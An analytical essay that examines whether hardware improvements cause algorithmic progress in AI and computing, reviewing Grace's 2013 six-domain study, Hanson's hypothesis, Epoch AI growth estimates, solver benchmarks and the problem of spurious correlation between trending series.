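# Do hardware gains cause algorithmic gains in AI, or do both have a common cause?

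## Hardware gains, algorithmic gains and what a causal link would mean

Computers do more useful work each year for two reasons. Engineers build hardware that performs more operations per second for the same money, and researchers find algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, that need fewer operations for the same result. Both improvements have compounded for decades. In 2013 Katja Grace, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the two had contributed similar gains in several fields, and the economist Robin Hanson asked whether better hardware had produced the better algorithms. The similarity seems odd because better chips depend on advances in physics and manufacturing, while someone could in principle have thought of a better algorithm using a much slower machine.

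If hardware gains cause algorithmic gains, slower growth in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which computer experiments are the input that produces better algorithms. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

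### One job, two ways to speed it up

A simple way to put a list of names in alphabetical order is to compare every name with every other. For one million names, this takes about 500 billion comparisons. A chip that makes 100 million comparisons a second needs about 83 minutes, and a chip ten times as fast needs a little over eight. Merge sort, which splits the list into halves, sorts each half in the same way and then merges them, needs only about 20 million comparisons, so the slower chip finishes in a fifth of a second. The faster chip gives a tenfold gain on a list of any length, while the gain from merge sort grows with the length, from about 50-fold for a thousand names to about 25,000-fold for a million.

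AI has had both hardware and algorithmic gains. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100, launched in 2016, and costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price in constant dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the improvement in performance per dollar at about 37 times. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does much better than the company's 2020 model GPT-3 on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, although both took the same amount of computation to train.

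### The quantities

"Compute" means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a computation. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, and a hardware gain in the strict sense is an increase in that number. Training compute is the number of operations in the run that produces a given AI model.

Research compute is the number of operations used in experiments to find better methods, excluding final training runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that researchers supply ideas and code, and use research compute to find out which ideas work. Research compute can far exceed training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training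 runs only 10 per cent.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so if the compute needed falls to a third, efficiency has tripled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. "Algorithmic" is used loosely here, because better training data also reduces the compute needed. Anson Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the measured progress.

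For a single change of method, the matching quantity is the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{\text{compute the old method needs to reach performance } P}{\text{compute the new method needs to reach performance } P}$$

Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then uses new methods to train a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. But suppose the company also tries the 2026 methods at the old scale of 10^25 operations, and the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model. The gain from the same methods is then only 2.5. Some of what the company would record as algorithmic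 progress therefore depended on its training runs having grown.

### How fast each is growing

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar, averaged across AI chip spending, rose by about 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets. It excludes running costs such as electricity and cooling, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

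Price-performance reflects prices as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e chip offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes a large margin. If Nvidia cut that margin, measured price-performance would jump without any advance in chipmaking.

Training compute has grown much faster. For the leading language models, it has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November). The most recent part of that trend is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used under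 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates had typically been too high.

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending rather than better hardware. Training costs have been growing about 3.5-fold a year, on Epoch AI's figures. Dividing fivefold annual growth in compute by 3.5-fold growth in cost leaves about 1.4-fold growth in price-performance, the number of operations each dollar buys. That is close to the 1.49 measured from chip sales, though the periods differ, so the agreement is only rough. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for over three-quarters of the rise in compute. Over five years, price-performance growth of 49 per cent a year would multiply training compute by about seven on a fixed budget, whereas fivefold annual growth multiplies it by more than 3,000.

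The extra money buys more chips and keeps them busy for longer. Another Epoch AI estimate is that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and a longer run on the same chips uses more compute without any improvement in hardware. Individual companies can differ greatly from the average. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

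Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3.5-fold. In February 2026 Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The falling price of running finished models is consistent with these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score drops fivefold to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

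These estimates may already be low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This measures capability, which also depends on compute, so it does not translate directly into a new efficiency estimate.

AI's algorithmic efficiency is rising several times faster than hardware price-performance. At the estimated sixfold a year, it doubles in under five months, while price-performance takes 20. Even at twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, it would be rising faster. But the sixfold estimate looks close to the growth rate of training compute. So whether hardware and algorithms seem to advance together depends on whether "hardware" means the compute a dollar buys or the compute companies use, which has grown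 mostly because of larger budgets.

### What could connect them

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a graph, with an arrow from each input to what it helps produce. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency each have an arrow to the capabilities of AI models, so both can improve models at the same time even if the two are unconnected. A claim that one causes the other requires a further arrow, or a chain of arrows, from hardware to algorithms or from algorithms to hardware.

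Steady progress in both hardware and algorithms cannot establish that hardware gains cause algorithmic gains. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will correlate closely over time, whether or not they are causally related. The useful evidence comes from departures from trend. For example, when hardware progress stalls, researchers can check whether algorithmic progress stalls afterward.

Hardware gains may cause algorithmic gains. When computation gets cheaper, researchers can run more experiments, have more reason to develop methods that only help in large runs, and are drawn to methods that suit the available chips. If this is right, a hardware slowdown with an unrelated origin, such as a physical limit in chipmaking, should slow algorithmic gains after some delay, provided that budgets and staffing stay on their previous course. But a company that spends more when chips stop getting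 cheaper can keep its research compute growing. Its algorithms may then improve as fast as before, even though they depend heavily on compute.

Some policy proposals already rely on that dependence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. The estimate assumes that research compute matters, so it is not evidence for that claim.

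The influence could also run from algorithms to hardware. Better methods can help engineers design chips. They also make AI products worth paying for, and the revenue finances more chips and more chip research. If so, algorithmic advances should come before hardware gains. The evidence since 2023 partly fits this. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold that year, a surge that Epoch AI places after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and rose rapidly only when buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell. Demand quickly increased the quantity of hardware, but any effect on price-performance came later, and the dates alone cannot show whether chip designers would have made the same progress anyway.

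A common cause, such as more research money, more trained engineers or a growing market for computing, could make hardware and algorithms improve together even if neither affected the other. In that case, the correlation should disappear once an analyst controls for that cause, and a shock that hits only chipmaking should not change algorithmic progress.

Similar rates of hardware and algorithmic progress may also need no causal explanation. With few fields to compare and wide margins of error, some rates will match by chance. Measurement can also create a match, because analysts often credit algorithms with whatever progress remains after they subtract the estimated contribution of compute. If they overestimate compute's contribution, they underestimate that of algorithms, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues had to estimate the effect of compute from three families of Meta's LLaMA models,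 and their estimate of yearly efficiency growth was four-, five- or twentyfold, depending on the family. Training models with both old and new methods at several levels of compute would expose such a measurement artefact.

Several of these patterns can hold at once. The fullest graph in Cunningham and colleagues contains a loop in which research compute helps produce better algorithms, better algorithms raise capabilities, more capable models bring in revenue, and revenue buys more compute. The question of which causes which then has no single answer, so the useful quantity to estimate is the strength of each effect. Economists express this strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of algorithmic progress to research compute were close to zero, a chip shortage would barely slow algorithmic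 progress through this route. If it were close to one, progress would fall almost in proportion to compute.

Hardware gains have been uneven since 2023, which allows a crude check on timing. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with a single bend to the capability scores of the best models. The bend fell in April 2024, after which scores rose almost twice as fast. Price-performance jumped only later, so cheaper operations can hardly have set off the acceleration, but the 2023 surge in the quantity of chips came early enough to have contributed. This is weak evidence, because the scores combine the effects of compute and algorithms, and because the same procedure detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average in simulated data that contained none.

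## What Grace's 2013 study measured and whether it supports a causal link

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gathers evidence on how fast algorithms had improved in Boolean satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. It estimates that gains from better algorithms across these fields were roughly "fifty to one hundred percent as large" as those from better hardware.

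Grace set out to measure how fast algorithms improve and whether they improve smoothly or in jumps, not to explain the similarity. Her publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted evidence on whether an intelligence explosion was likely. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had framed this as a question about the returns an AI would get from reinvesting its abilities in faster computers or better algorithms. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware. Grace does not argue that hardware gains cause algorithmic gains.

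### Solvers timed on the same machine

The cleanest data are on Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, or proves that none exist. Grace used results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 rounds of a SAT competition. The organisers ran the solvers on the same model of processor in 2007 and 2009, so improvements between those rounds came from software.

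For each of 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive rounds, Grace divided the best time in the later round by the best time in the earlier one. From 2007 to 2009, this ratio averaged 0.75, so solution times fell by 13 per cent a year. From 2009 to 2011 they fell by 36 per cent a year, but the organisers had by then switched to newer processors with more memory. Grace thought the acceleration was probably too large to result from the new machines alone. On randomly generated problems, solution times on fixed hardware fell by 6 or 23 per cent a year, depending on whether she used the 25th or the 75th percentile. Her summary gives a range of 5–15 per cent a year.

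The rates behind these averages vary a lot. Over the whole period, performance on handcrafted and industrial problems that at first took over 100 seconds improved by 24 per cent a year, while performance on those that took under a second improved by 9 per cent. The averaging also understates progress somewhat, because a problem that some solver happened to finish unusually quickly in one round has less room to improve in the next.

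The speed-ups in operations research are much larger. In mixed integer programming (MIP), a solver finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. The solver developer Robert Bixby tested versions of CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, and Grace inferred that he had used a single type of machine. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports a total speed-up of 29,530-fold, which is about 1.9-fold a year.

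Grace also cites a talk by the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who reported that solvers became about twice as fast every year from 1988 to 2003 on a production-planning problem. Bixby gives what appear to be the underlying timings, for a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of about 43,500 times from software alone.

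A more famous version of this example appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by advisers to the US president. They wrote that the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. They attributed a factor of 1,000 of this 43-million-fold gain to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to algorithms. The 82 years can't have been timed, and seems to be the Pentium timing of 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000, an estimate of hardware progress. The 43-million-fold gain is therefore apparently the measured factor of 43,000 multiplied by an assumed factor of 1,000.

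Other optimisation problems are less informative. For one class of linear programs, in which no quantity has to be a whole number, Grace cites a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms and a 1,600-fold gain from hardware over an unspecified period before 2004. In employee scheduling, researchers obtained their published scores on whatever machines were standard at the time, so the data do not separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains.

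### Chess and Go

Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Elo is a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the game points. To divide those 50 Elo points between hardware and software, Grace needed to know how many points a faster machine adds, and her sources disagreed. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated in 1991 that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program look one move deeper, which was worth about 200 points at moderate playing strength. They tried to confirm this with the record from 1978 to 1989, when the best programs gained 200 points for every level of depth that hardware added. But crediting the whole rise to hardware implies that chess software made almost no progress in those 11 years, which Grace found implausible.

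The ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) show how easily hardware gains and algorithmic gains can be confused. From 2007 to 2012, all the progress at the top of its list came in one jump around the end of 2008. The association had just moved some programs to new computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. A new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from Rybka 2.3.1 at the same time, so hardware may not account for the whole jump, even though it would seem to from the list alone.

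Grace separated the two by looking at two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT. Both also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, and neither had changed its hardware, so the new engine really was stronger. The Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points. That is also how much the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time, which supports the following division:

$$\text{Swedish jump} \approx \text{gain from Rybka 3 (as on the other lists)} + \text{gain from new machines (about 120 points)}$$

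This works only if Rybka 3 benefited from the new machines about as much as the average program. An engine written to use four cores at once would have benefited more than an old engine that used one. The lists are also imperfect. In 2012 every top engine on CEGT lost around 200 points at once, probably because the list's maintainers had changed their method. Grace still accepted the 2008 jump as real because it appeared on all three lists.

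She then tried to divide the 120 points further. Other comparisons suggested 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 for the 64-bit system, which left between 0 and 30 for doubling processor speed. Estimates on chess forums put the gain from doubling speed at 60, and Levy and Newborn's figures work out at about 77. If processors double in speed every 18 months, hardware accounts for anywhere from none to all of the 50 points a year by these estimates. Grace wrote that the estimates were very noisy but consistent with hardware causing half of the progress, though they are also consistent with almost any other share.

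Go programs improved by about one stone, the unit of handicap, a year. In experiments with several programs, doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and less at higher levels. But competitors on the main Go server could use any hardware they liked, and often brought better machines to important tournaments. So Grace had a good estimate of how much extra computation improves a Go program, but little information on how much computation the programs had used over the years.

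### Physics, factoring and machine learning

The physics figures come from a 2004 report that made the case for large-scale simulation to the US Department of Energy. One of its charts shows hardware and other improvements contributing about equally to progress in simulations of magnetic fusion. For simulations of spin systems, which model magnetic materials, faster computers contributed three orders of magnitude of improvement between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms contributed another seven. Grace warned that the report's examples were probably chosen to show progress.

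Grace did not estimate how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware and how much from algorithms. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time spent on a record, adjusted roughly for processor speed, had also risen about 10,000-fold since 1990. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Grace needed to know how much computation the older methods would require to factor a 222-digit number, and she could not find a reasonable figure.

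Grace also did not divide progress in machine learning between hardware and algorithms. The data there are mostly accuracy scores. Reported accuracy in parsing sentences, for example, rose from 60–77 per cent in 1989 to 90 per cent in 1992 and 93.2 per cent in 2008, on tests that are not strictly comparable. Scores also depend on the amount of training data. In two studies of speech transcription, the error rate fell by a constant amount each time the data grew by a constant factor. Better scores could therefore reflect better methods, faster machines or more data. The headline comparison excludes machine learning, the domain closest to modern AI.

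### How well the headline fits the parts

Grace's estimate that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains makes sense only on a logarithmic scale. If hardware makes a program 100 times faster and algorithms make it 10 times faster, the algorithmic gain is 50 per cent as large, because the logarithm of 10 is half that of 100. On this scale, 100 per cent means that hardware and algorithms contributed equally, and 50 per cent means that algorithms produced a third of total progress.

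The table applies this scale to the cases she reports. Where she gives no hardware figure, the table uses an assumed doubling of processor speed every 18 months, which matches the thousandfold gain over 15 years in the production-planning example.

| Case | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, industrial and handcrafted, 2007–09 | 13% less time a year | doubling every 18 months (assumed) | 31% |
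| Chess, Go and fusion simulation | about half of progress | about half of progress | about 100% |
| One class of linear programs, before 2004 | 3,300-fold | 1,600-fold | 110% |
| MIP, 1991–2007 | 29,530-fold | doubling every 18 months (assumed) | 139% |
| Production planning, 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 154% |
| Spin systems, 1970–95 | 10-million-fold | 1,000-fold | 233% |
| Factoring, machine learning | not separated | not separated | unknown |

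Only chess, Go and fusion fall within the range, and they have the weakest evidence. The SAT figure is well below it, and most of the optimisation figures are above it. Assuming a slower hardware trend would not bring them all into the range. With a doubling every two years, the SAT figure rises to about 40 per cent, but the MIP figure rises to about 186 per cent. Later solver data are also uneven. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) reports that algorithms produced a ninefold gain on linear programs and a 50-fold gain on MIP, while hardware produced a 20-fold gain.

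Grace's headline result is best read as a rough impression that algorithmic gains are usually of the same order as hardware gains. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the 50–100 per cent range "with low confidence", which seems the right level of confidence.

### Subtracting hardware

Where Grace had no fixed-hardware test, she proposed crediting software with the residual, the progress left after subtracting an approximate contribution from hardware:

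$$\log(\text{algorithmic gain}) = \log(\text{total gain}) - \log(\text{hardware gain})$$

This assumes that a faster machine speeds up every program by the same factor. Suppose an old program solves one problem an hour on an old machine and 10 on a new one. A new program, written for machines with plenty of memory, solves two an hour on the old machine and 100 on the new one. The total gain is 100-fold. If the user buys the new machine first, hardware accounts for a factor of 10 and the program for the other 10. If the user installs the new program first, the program accounts for a factor of only two and the machine for 50. On the logarithmic scale, the share due to algorithms is 50 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second, although the total gain is the same.

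The difference may be negligible over a small step, such as one new processor, but it can be large over decades. AI Impacts' *Research topic* says of work like Grace's that estimates from small changes become less valid over longer distances, partly because programmers have to design software to use particular hardware. Bixby calculated that current MIP software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a current machine by a factor of about 400. This comparison illustrates the progress in algorithms, but it assumes that the current software would run properly with a 1991 machine's memory.

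The residual also includes anything else that improved performance, such as extra training data.

### Selection and choice of measure

Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been especially fast or slow. She therefore trusted competitions, where the organisers choose the problems in advance, more than retrospective surveys. For example, João Marques-Silva picked a set of problems to illustrate the progress of SAT solvers. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, roughly a 180,000-fold improvement, whereas 13 per cent a year would give less than a threefold improvement over those seven years. A second table from Marques-Silva gives the 1994 time for the same problem as 311 seconds, so even the starting point is uncertain by a factor of nearly six.

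Even if the problems within each field were chosen carefully, the choice of fields could still bias the results. A commenter in the online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought the fields had been chosen largely because their data were easy to obtain. Grace expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than others, especially when researchers use the measure as a target. This could partly explain why algorithmic progress looked similar to hardware progress. Hardware improves exceptionally fast, so a sample that favours fast-improving algorithms will contain more fields that seem to keep up with it.

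The apparent rate of progress also depends on how it is measured. Each time a chess program's speed doubles, it examines about twice as many positions, but its Elo rating rises by a roughly constant amount. Grace found steeply diminishing progress in much of machine learning, but she measured it in percentage points of accuracy. A rise from 30 to 31 per cent removes one error in 70, while a rise from 90 to 91 removes one in ten. Progress could therefore look steady when measured by the proportion of errors removed, even where accuracy scores flatten out.

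### Why the shares cannot identify a cause

Even if all of these problems were solved and researchers knew that hardware and algorithms had each improved 1,000-fold over 20 years, doubling about every two years on average, very different histories could have produced those gains.

Perhaps chips improve for reasons unrelated to algorithms, and each doubling of chip speed lets programmers test enough ideas to double the efficiency of their algorithms. Or perhaps a growing software market funds research on both chips and algorithms, and programmers would have found the same algorithms on old machines. Hardware and algorithmic progress may also be unrelated, with chipmakers benefiting from advances in physics and programmers from advances in mathematics, in which case the equal rates of improvement are a coincidence.

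In all of these histories, the total gain is a millionfold, and removing the hardware gain leaves a 1,000-fold algorithmic gain, which is 100 per cent as large as the hardware gain. Their results differ only when something interrupts the trend. The next table shows the hardware and algorithmic gains, in that order, after 20 years if an interruption comes at year 10, when both have reached about 32-fold.

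| History | No interruption | Chip progress stops at year 10 | Software market stops growing at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips produce better algorithms | 1,000 / 1,000 | 32 / 32 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| A growing market drives both | 1,000 / 1,000 | 32 / 1,000 | 32 / 32 |
| Separate causes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 32 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Nearly all of Grace's evidence belongs in the "no interruption" column. Her fixed-hardware tests do not help with this, because they measure how much better a new program is, not whether faster hardware helped people develop it. The SAT competition used the same machines in 2007 and 2009, but entrants could develop their solvers on any machine they liked. Rybka 3's developers may also have used faster computers to try out more ideas. If so, hardware caused part of the engine's improvement, but all of it would still count as software progress in the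 lists with unchanged hardware.

Grace examines one causal claim, that open-source chess engines led to a burst of progress by letting programmers share ideas. The programmer of Houdini, the top-rated engine at the time, said he owed a great deal to open-source programs. But ratings had improved steadily for decades, jumped in 2008 and then stopped rising, so she found no recent acceleration to attribute to open source. A similar test for hardware would require knowing when programmers' machines began to improve faster or slower. Grace collected hardly any data on the inputs to algorithm research, because they are harder to measure than the results.

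### Two rising series

Plotting hardware against algorithms year by year would not solve the problem, because steadily growing series correlate whatever their causes. Both are below average in the early years and above it in the later ones. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) recounts the statistician Udny Yule's famous 1926 example, in which the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England and the mortality rate in England and Wales both fell between 1866 and 1911 and had a correlation of 0.95.

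Philosophers have discussed the same problem in connection with Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which says roughly that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both. Elliott Sober argued against it in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001). Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain are correlated because both have risen over time, each for its own reasons. In a passage San Pedro quotes in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, Sober writes that nobody feels driven to look for a common cause.

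Unrelated series can appear related even without a steady trend. A random walk moves up or down by a random amount at each step, and two unrelated walks often appear related because each value stays close to the one before it. Five hundred steps therefore contain far less information than 500 independent observations. More flexible statistics do not remove this problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes simulations in which 1,000 pairs of unrelated walks produced substantial values of distance correlation, a measure that can detect nonlinear relationships.

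One remedy is to add the trend to the analysis, as *On spurious regressions with trending variables* does with Yule's data, and check whether departures from the trend coincide. The toy example has no departures, so even this would not help there. Comparing Grace's fields also cannot show whether algorithms improve faster where hardware does, because most of the fields have only one rough average rate of algorithmic progress, and all of them drew on much the same improvement in general-purpose processors.

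### What support remains

Rising series correlate whatever their growth rates, so the argument about trends does not explain why hardware and algorithms should improve at similar rates. This similarity puzzled Robin Hanson, who used a draft of Grace's study in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. Very few technologies have improved as fast as computer hardware. If algorithms improve at anything like the same pace, a shared explanation would make this less surprising than two unrelated causes would.

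The support is weak, however, because the match is loose. The ratios range from about 31 to 233 per cent, so there is no common rate for a theory to explain, only a tendency for algorithms to improve quickly in fields that researchers found worth measuring. The evidence also does not favour any one explanation, since hardware could drive algorithms or a growing market could drive both.

Some of the data count against the idea that hardware alone determines how fast algorithms improve. Bixby reported little progress in linear programming algorithms after 2004, while Gurobi's mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver became about 39 times faster between 2009 and 2015 on unchanged hardware. Developers of both kinds of algorithm had access to the same computers. Faster machines may still have been necessary for the MIP gains, but they were evidently not enough to keep linear programming algorithms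 improving.

The closest thing to a mechanism in Grace's study is an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, explaining how Geoffrey Hinton's team won a 2012 image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, when everyone else had about 25. LeCun wrote that the team used an old method, a convolutional neural network, and he credited their success to very efficient code for graphics processors. The code let them train a model in about a week on a single machine and spend eight months trying variations. This is one researcher's account of one result, but in it, faster computation both made a known method practical and helped people improve it.

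## Hanson's hypothesis that hardware drives algorithms, and the test of slowing processors

In a June 2013 post, Hanson noted that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and he quoted passages from Grace's draft suggesting that algorithms had improved at a roughly comparable rate. According to these passages, hardware improved performance on sparse linear systems by four orders of magnitude over 25 years, and software improved it by six. For simulations of many interacting bodies, hardware contributed seven orders of magnitude over 30 years and software contributed ten.

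Hanson was puzzled that such different people develop hardware and algorithms. Chips come from huge companies that coordinate closely and rely mostly on their own research, while algorithms come from many scattered specialists who watch and copy one another and concentrate on their own problems. He guessed that gains in both had a common cause and considered four candidates.

Hanson favoured the explanation that hardware gains drive algorithmic gains. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on the computers of the day. As computers improve, people can explore more of these ideas, and some beat the best existing method. Hanson thought other explanations were less likely. Hardware and algorithms are both digital, so their developers can reason about them formally, but many other digital technologies improve much more slowly. Hardware and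 algorithm developers both use software, but accounts of their work rarely give much credit to better software tools. New algorithms might also make each generation of chips possible, but this didn't match the accounts Hanson had heard.

His case for this was weak. The hypothesis roughly fitted what he had heard about how people design algorithms, and the other three candidates seemed worse. Elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete, and his leaves out research funding and demand.

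Gains in serial hardware, which performs one operation after another, had recently slowed, while gains in parallel hardware, which performs many at once, had not. Hanson's hypothesis led him to predict that serial algorithms would improve more slowly from then on, and parallel algorithms as fast as before. He expected gains in parallel hardware to slow too, once power limits force chipmakers to adopt reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing information. Algorithmic gains should then slow by a comparable amount. If he was right, governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, because better algorithms would arrive anyway, if a bit later. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would also be less likely to make huge gains.

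On 5 June Hanson added that hardware gains may also let people use better algorithms that they already knew but that could not work on smaller machines. Some algorithms scale well but have a large initial overhead, and users may be slowly switching to them as their machines grow.

### Objections, and Barnett's three sources

Several commenters questioned whether the influence runs from hardware to algorithms. One, citing a former colleague in chip-design software, argued that chipmakers depend on algorithms to lay out circuits, correct the masks that print them and find faults. Another replied that programs could already design much smaller circuits, but that physicists and chemists had yet to find ways to make them.

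An objection that matters more for Hanson's prediction is that progress in serial algorithms could slow regardless of what happened to chips. Any method that has to look at every item in a list of N items needs at least N steps, so once researchers have a method that takes about N log N steps, there is little left to gain. A commenter also doubted that parallel hardware would bring much that was new, because the programs that benefit most from many processors, such as physics simulations and graphics, had run in parallel since the 1980s.

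Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, by Matthew Barnett, later divided algorithmic progress into three sources. Some theoretical insights improve performance as soon as people adopt them. Other insights work only at a large enough scale, so their adoption waits for better hardware. Researchers find still other improvements by experiment, which can take a lot of computation. Barnett argues that theory alone would not explain why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, but that the other two sources would, because in both cases hardware determines how fast algorithms improve. Hanson's original proposal was about experiments, and his 5 June addition was about insights that need scale.

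Barnett recommends adopting this conclusion only tentatively. He has also responded to the suggestion that a third factor, such as economic growth, might drive both hardware and algorithmic gains. He argues that other technologies sharing that factor should then have improved as fast as computers. This is a good argument against very general causes, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to computing, such as demand for it.

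### What happened when processors slowed

Mathematical programming is a good place to test the prediction because people have kept old solvers that still run. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Thorsten Koch and three colleagues, compares software and machines from the start and end of a period when processor clock speeds largely stopped rising.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* isolates the effect of hardware by timing code that had not changed. According to its slides, the 2000 version of CPLEX took an average of 1,146 seconds on 16 network-flow problems with an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds with a recent Core i7, a gain of about 20-fold. The 2019 version also took 56 seconds on the Core i7, which confirms that this part of the code had not improved. When the processor's other cores were busy, the time rose to 121 seconds,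 so 20-fold is a generous estimate of the hardware's gain in serial speed.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Koch and colleagues ran old and new solvers on the same Core i7 and took the fastest solver from each era for each problem. The comparison covers 56 linear programs and 105 mixed-integer programs (MIPs) that solvers from both eras could solve within 24 hours. The table converts the results into yearly rates, using their 20-year span, and compares them with the production-planning example from the 2010 presidential report.

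| Source of gain | Period | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, production planning (assumed) | 1988–2003 | 1,000-fold | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Algorithms, production planning | 1988–2003 | 43,000-fold | 104% | 1.0 years |
| Hardware, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 16% | 4.6 years |
| Linear programming algorithms | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% | 6.3 years |
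| MIP algorithms | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% | 3.5 years |

On these figures, Hanson's prediction looks right. Hardware took about three times as long to double in the later period. The production-planning example is a linear programming problem, so it is best compared with the later ninefold gain, and on that comparison the algorithmic doubling time became more than six times as long. MIP algorithms also improved far more slowly than those in the production-planning example, though still faster than hardware.

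### How much of the slowdown is real

The early figure describes one problem. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticize the presidential report for drawing a broad conclusion from linear solvers, "just a single example". The report also illustrated the solvers' progress with a single model. Gains vary enormously between problems. In a selection of nine that Koch and colleagues list, the combined gain from new machines and software ranges from 33-fold to 43,725-fold.

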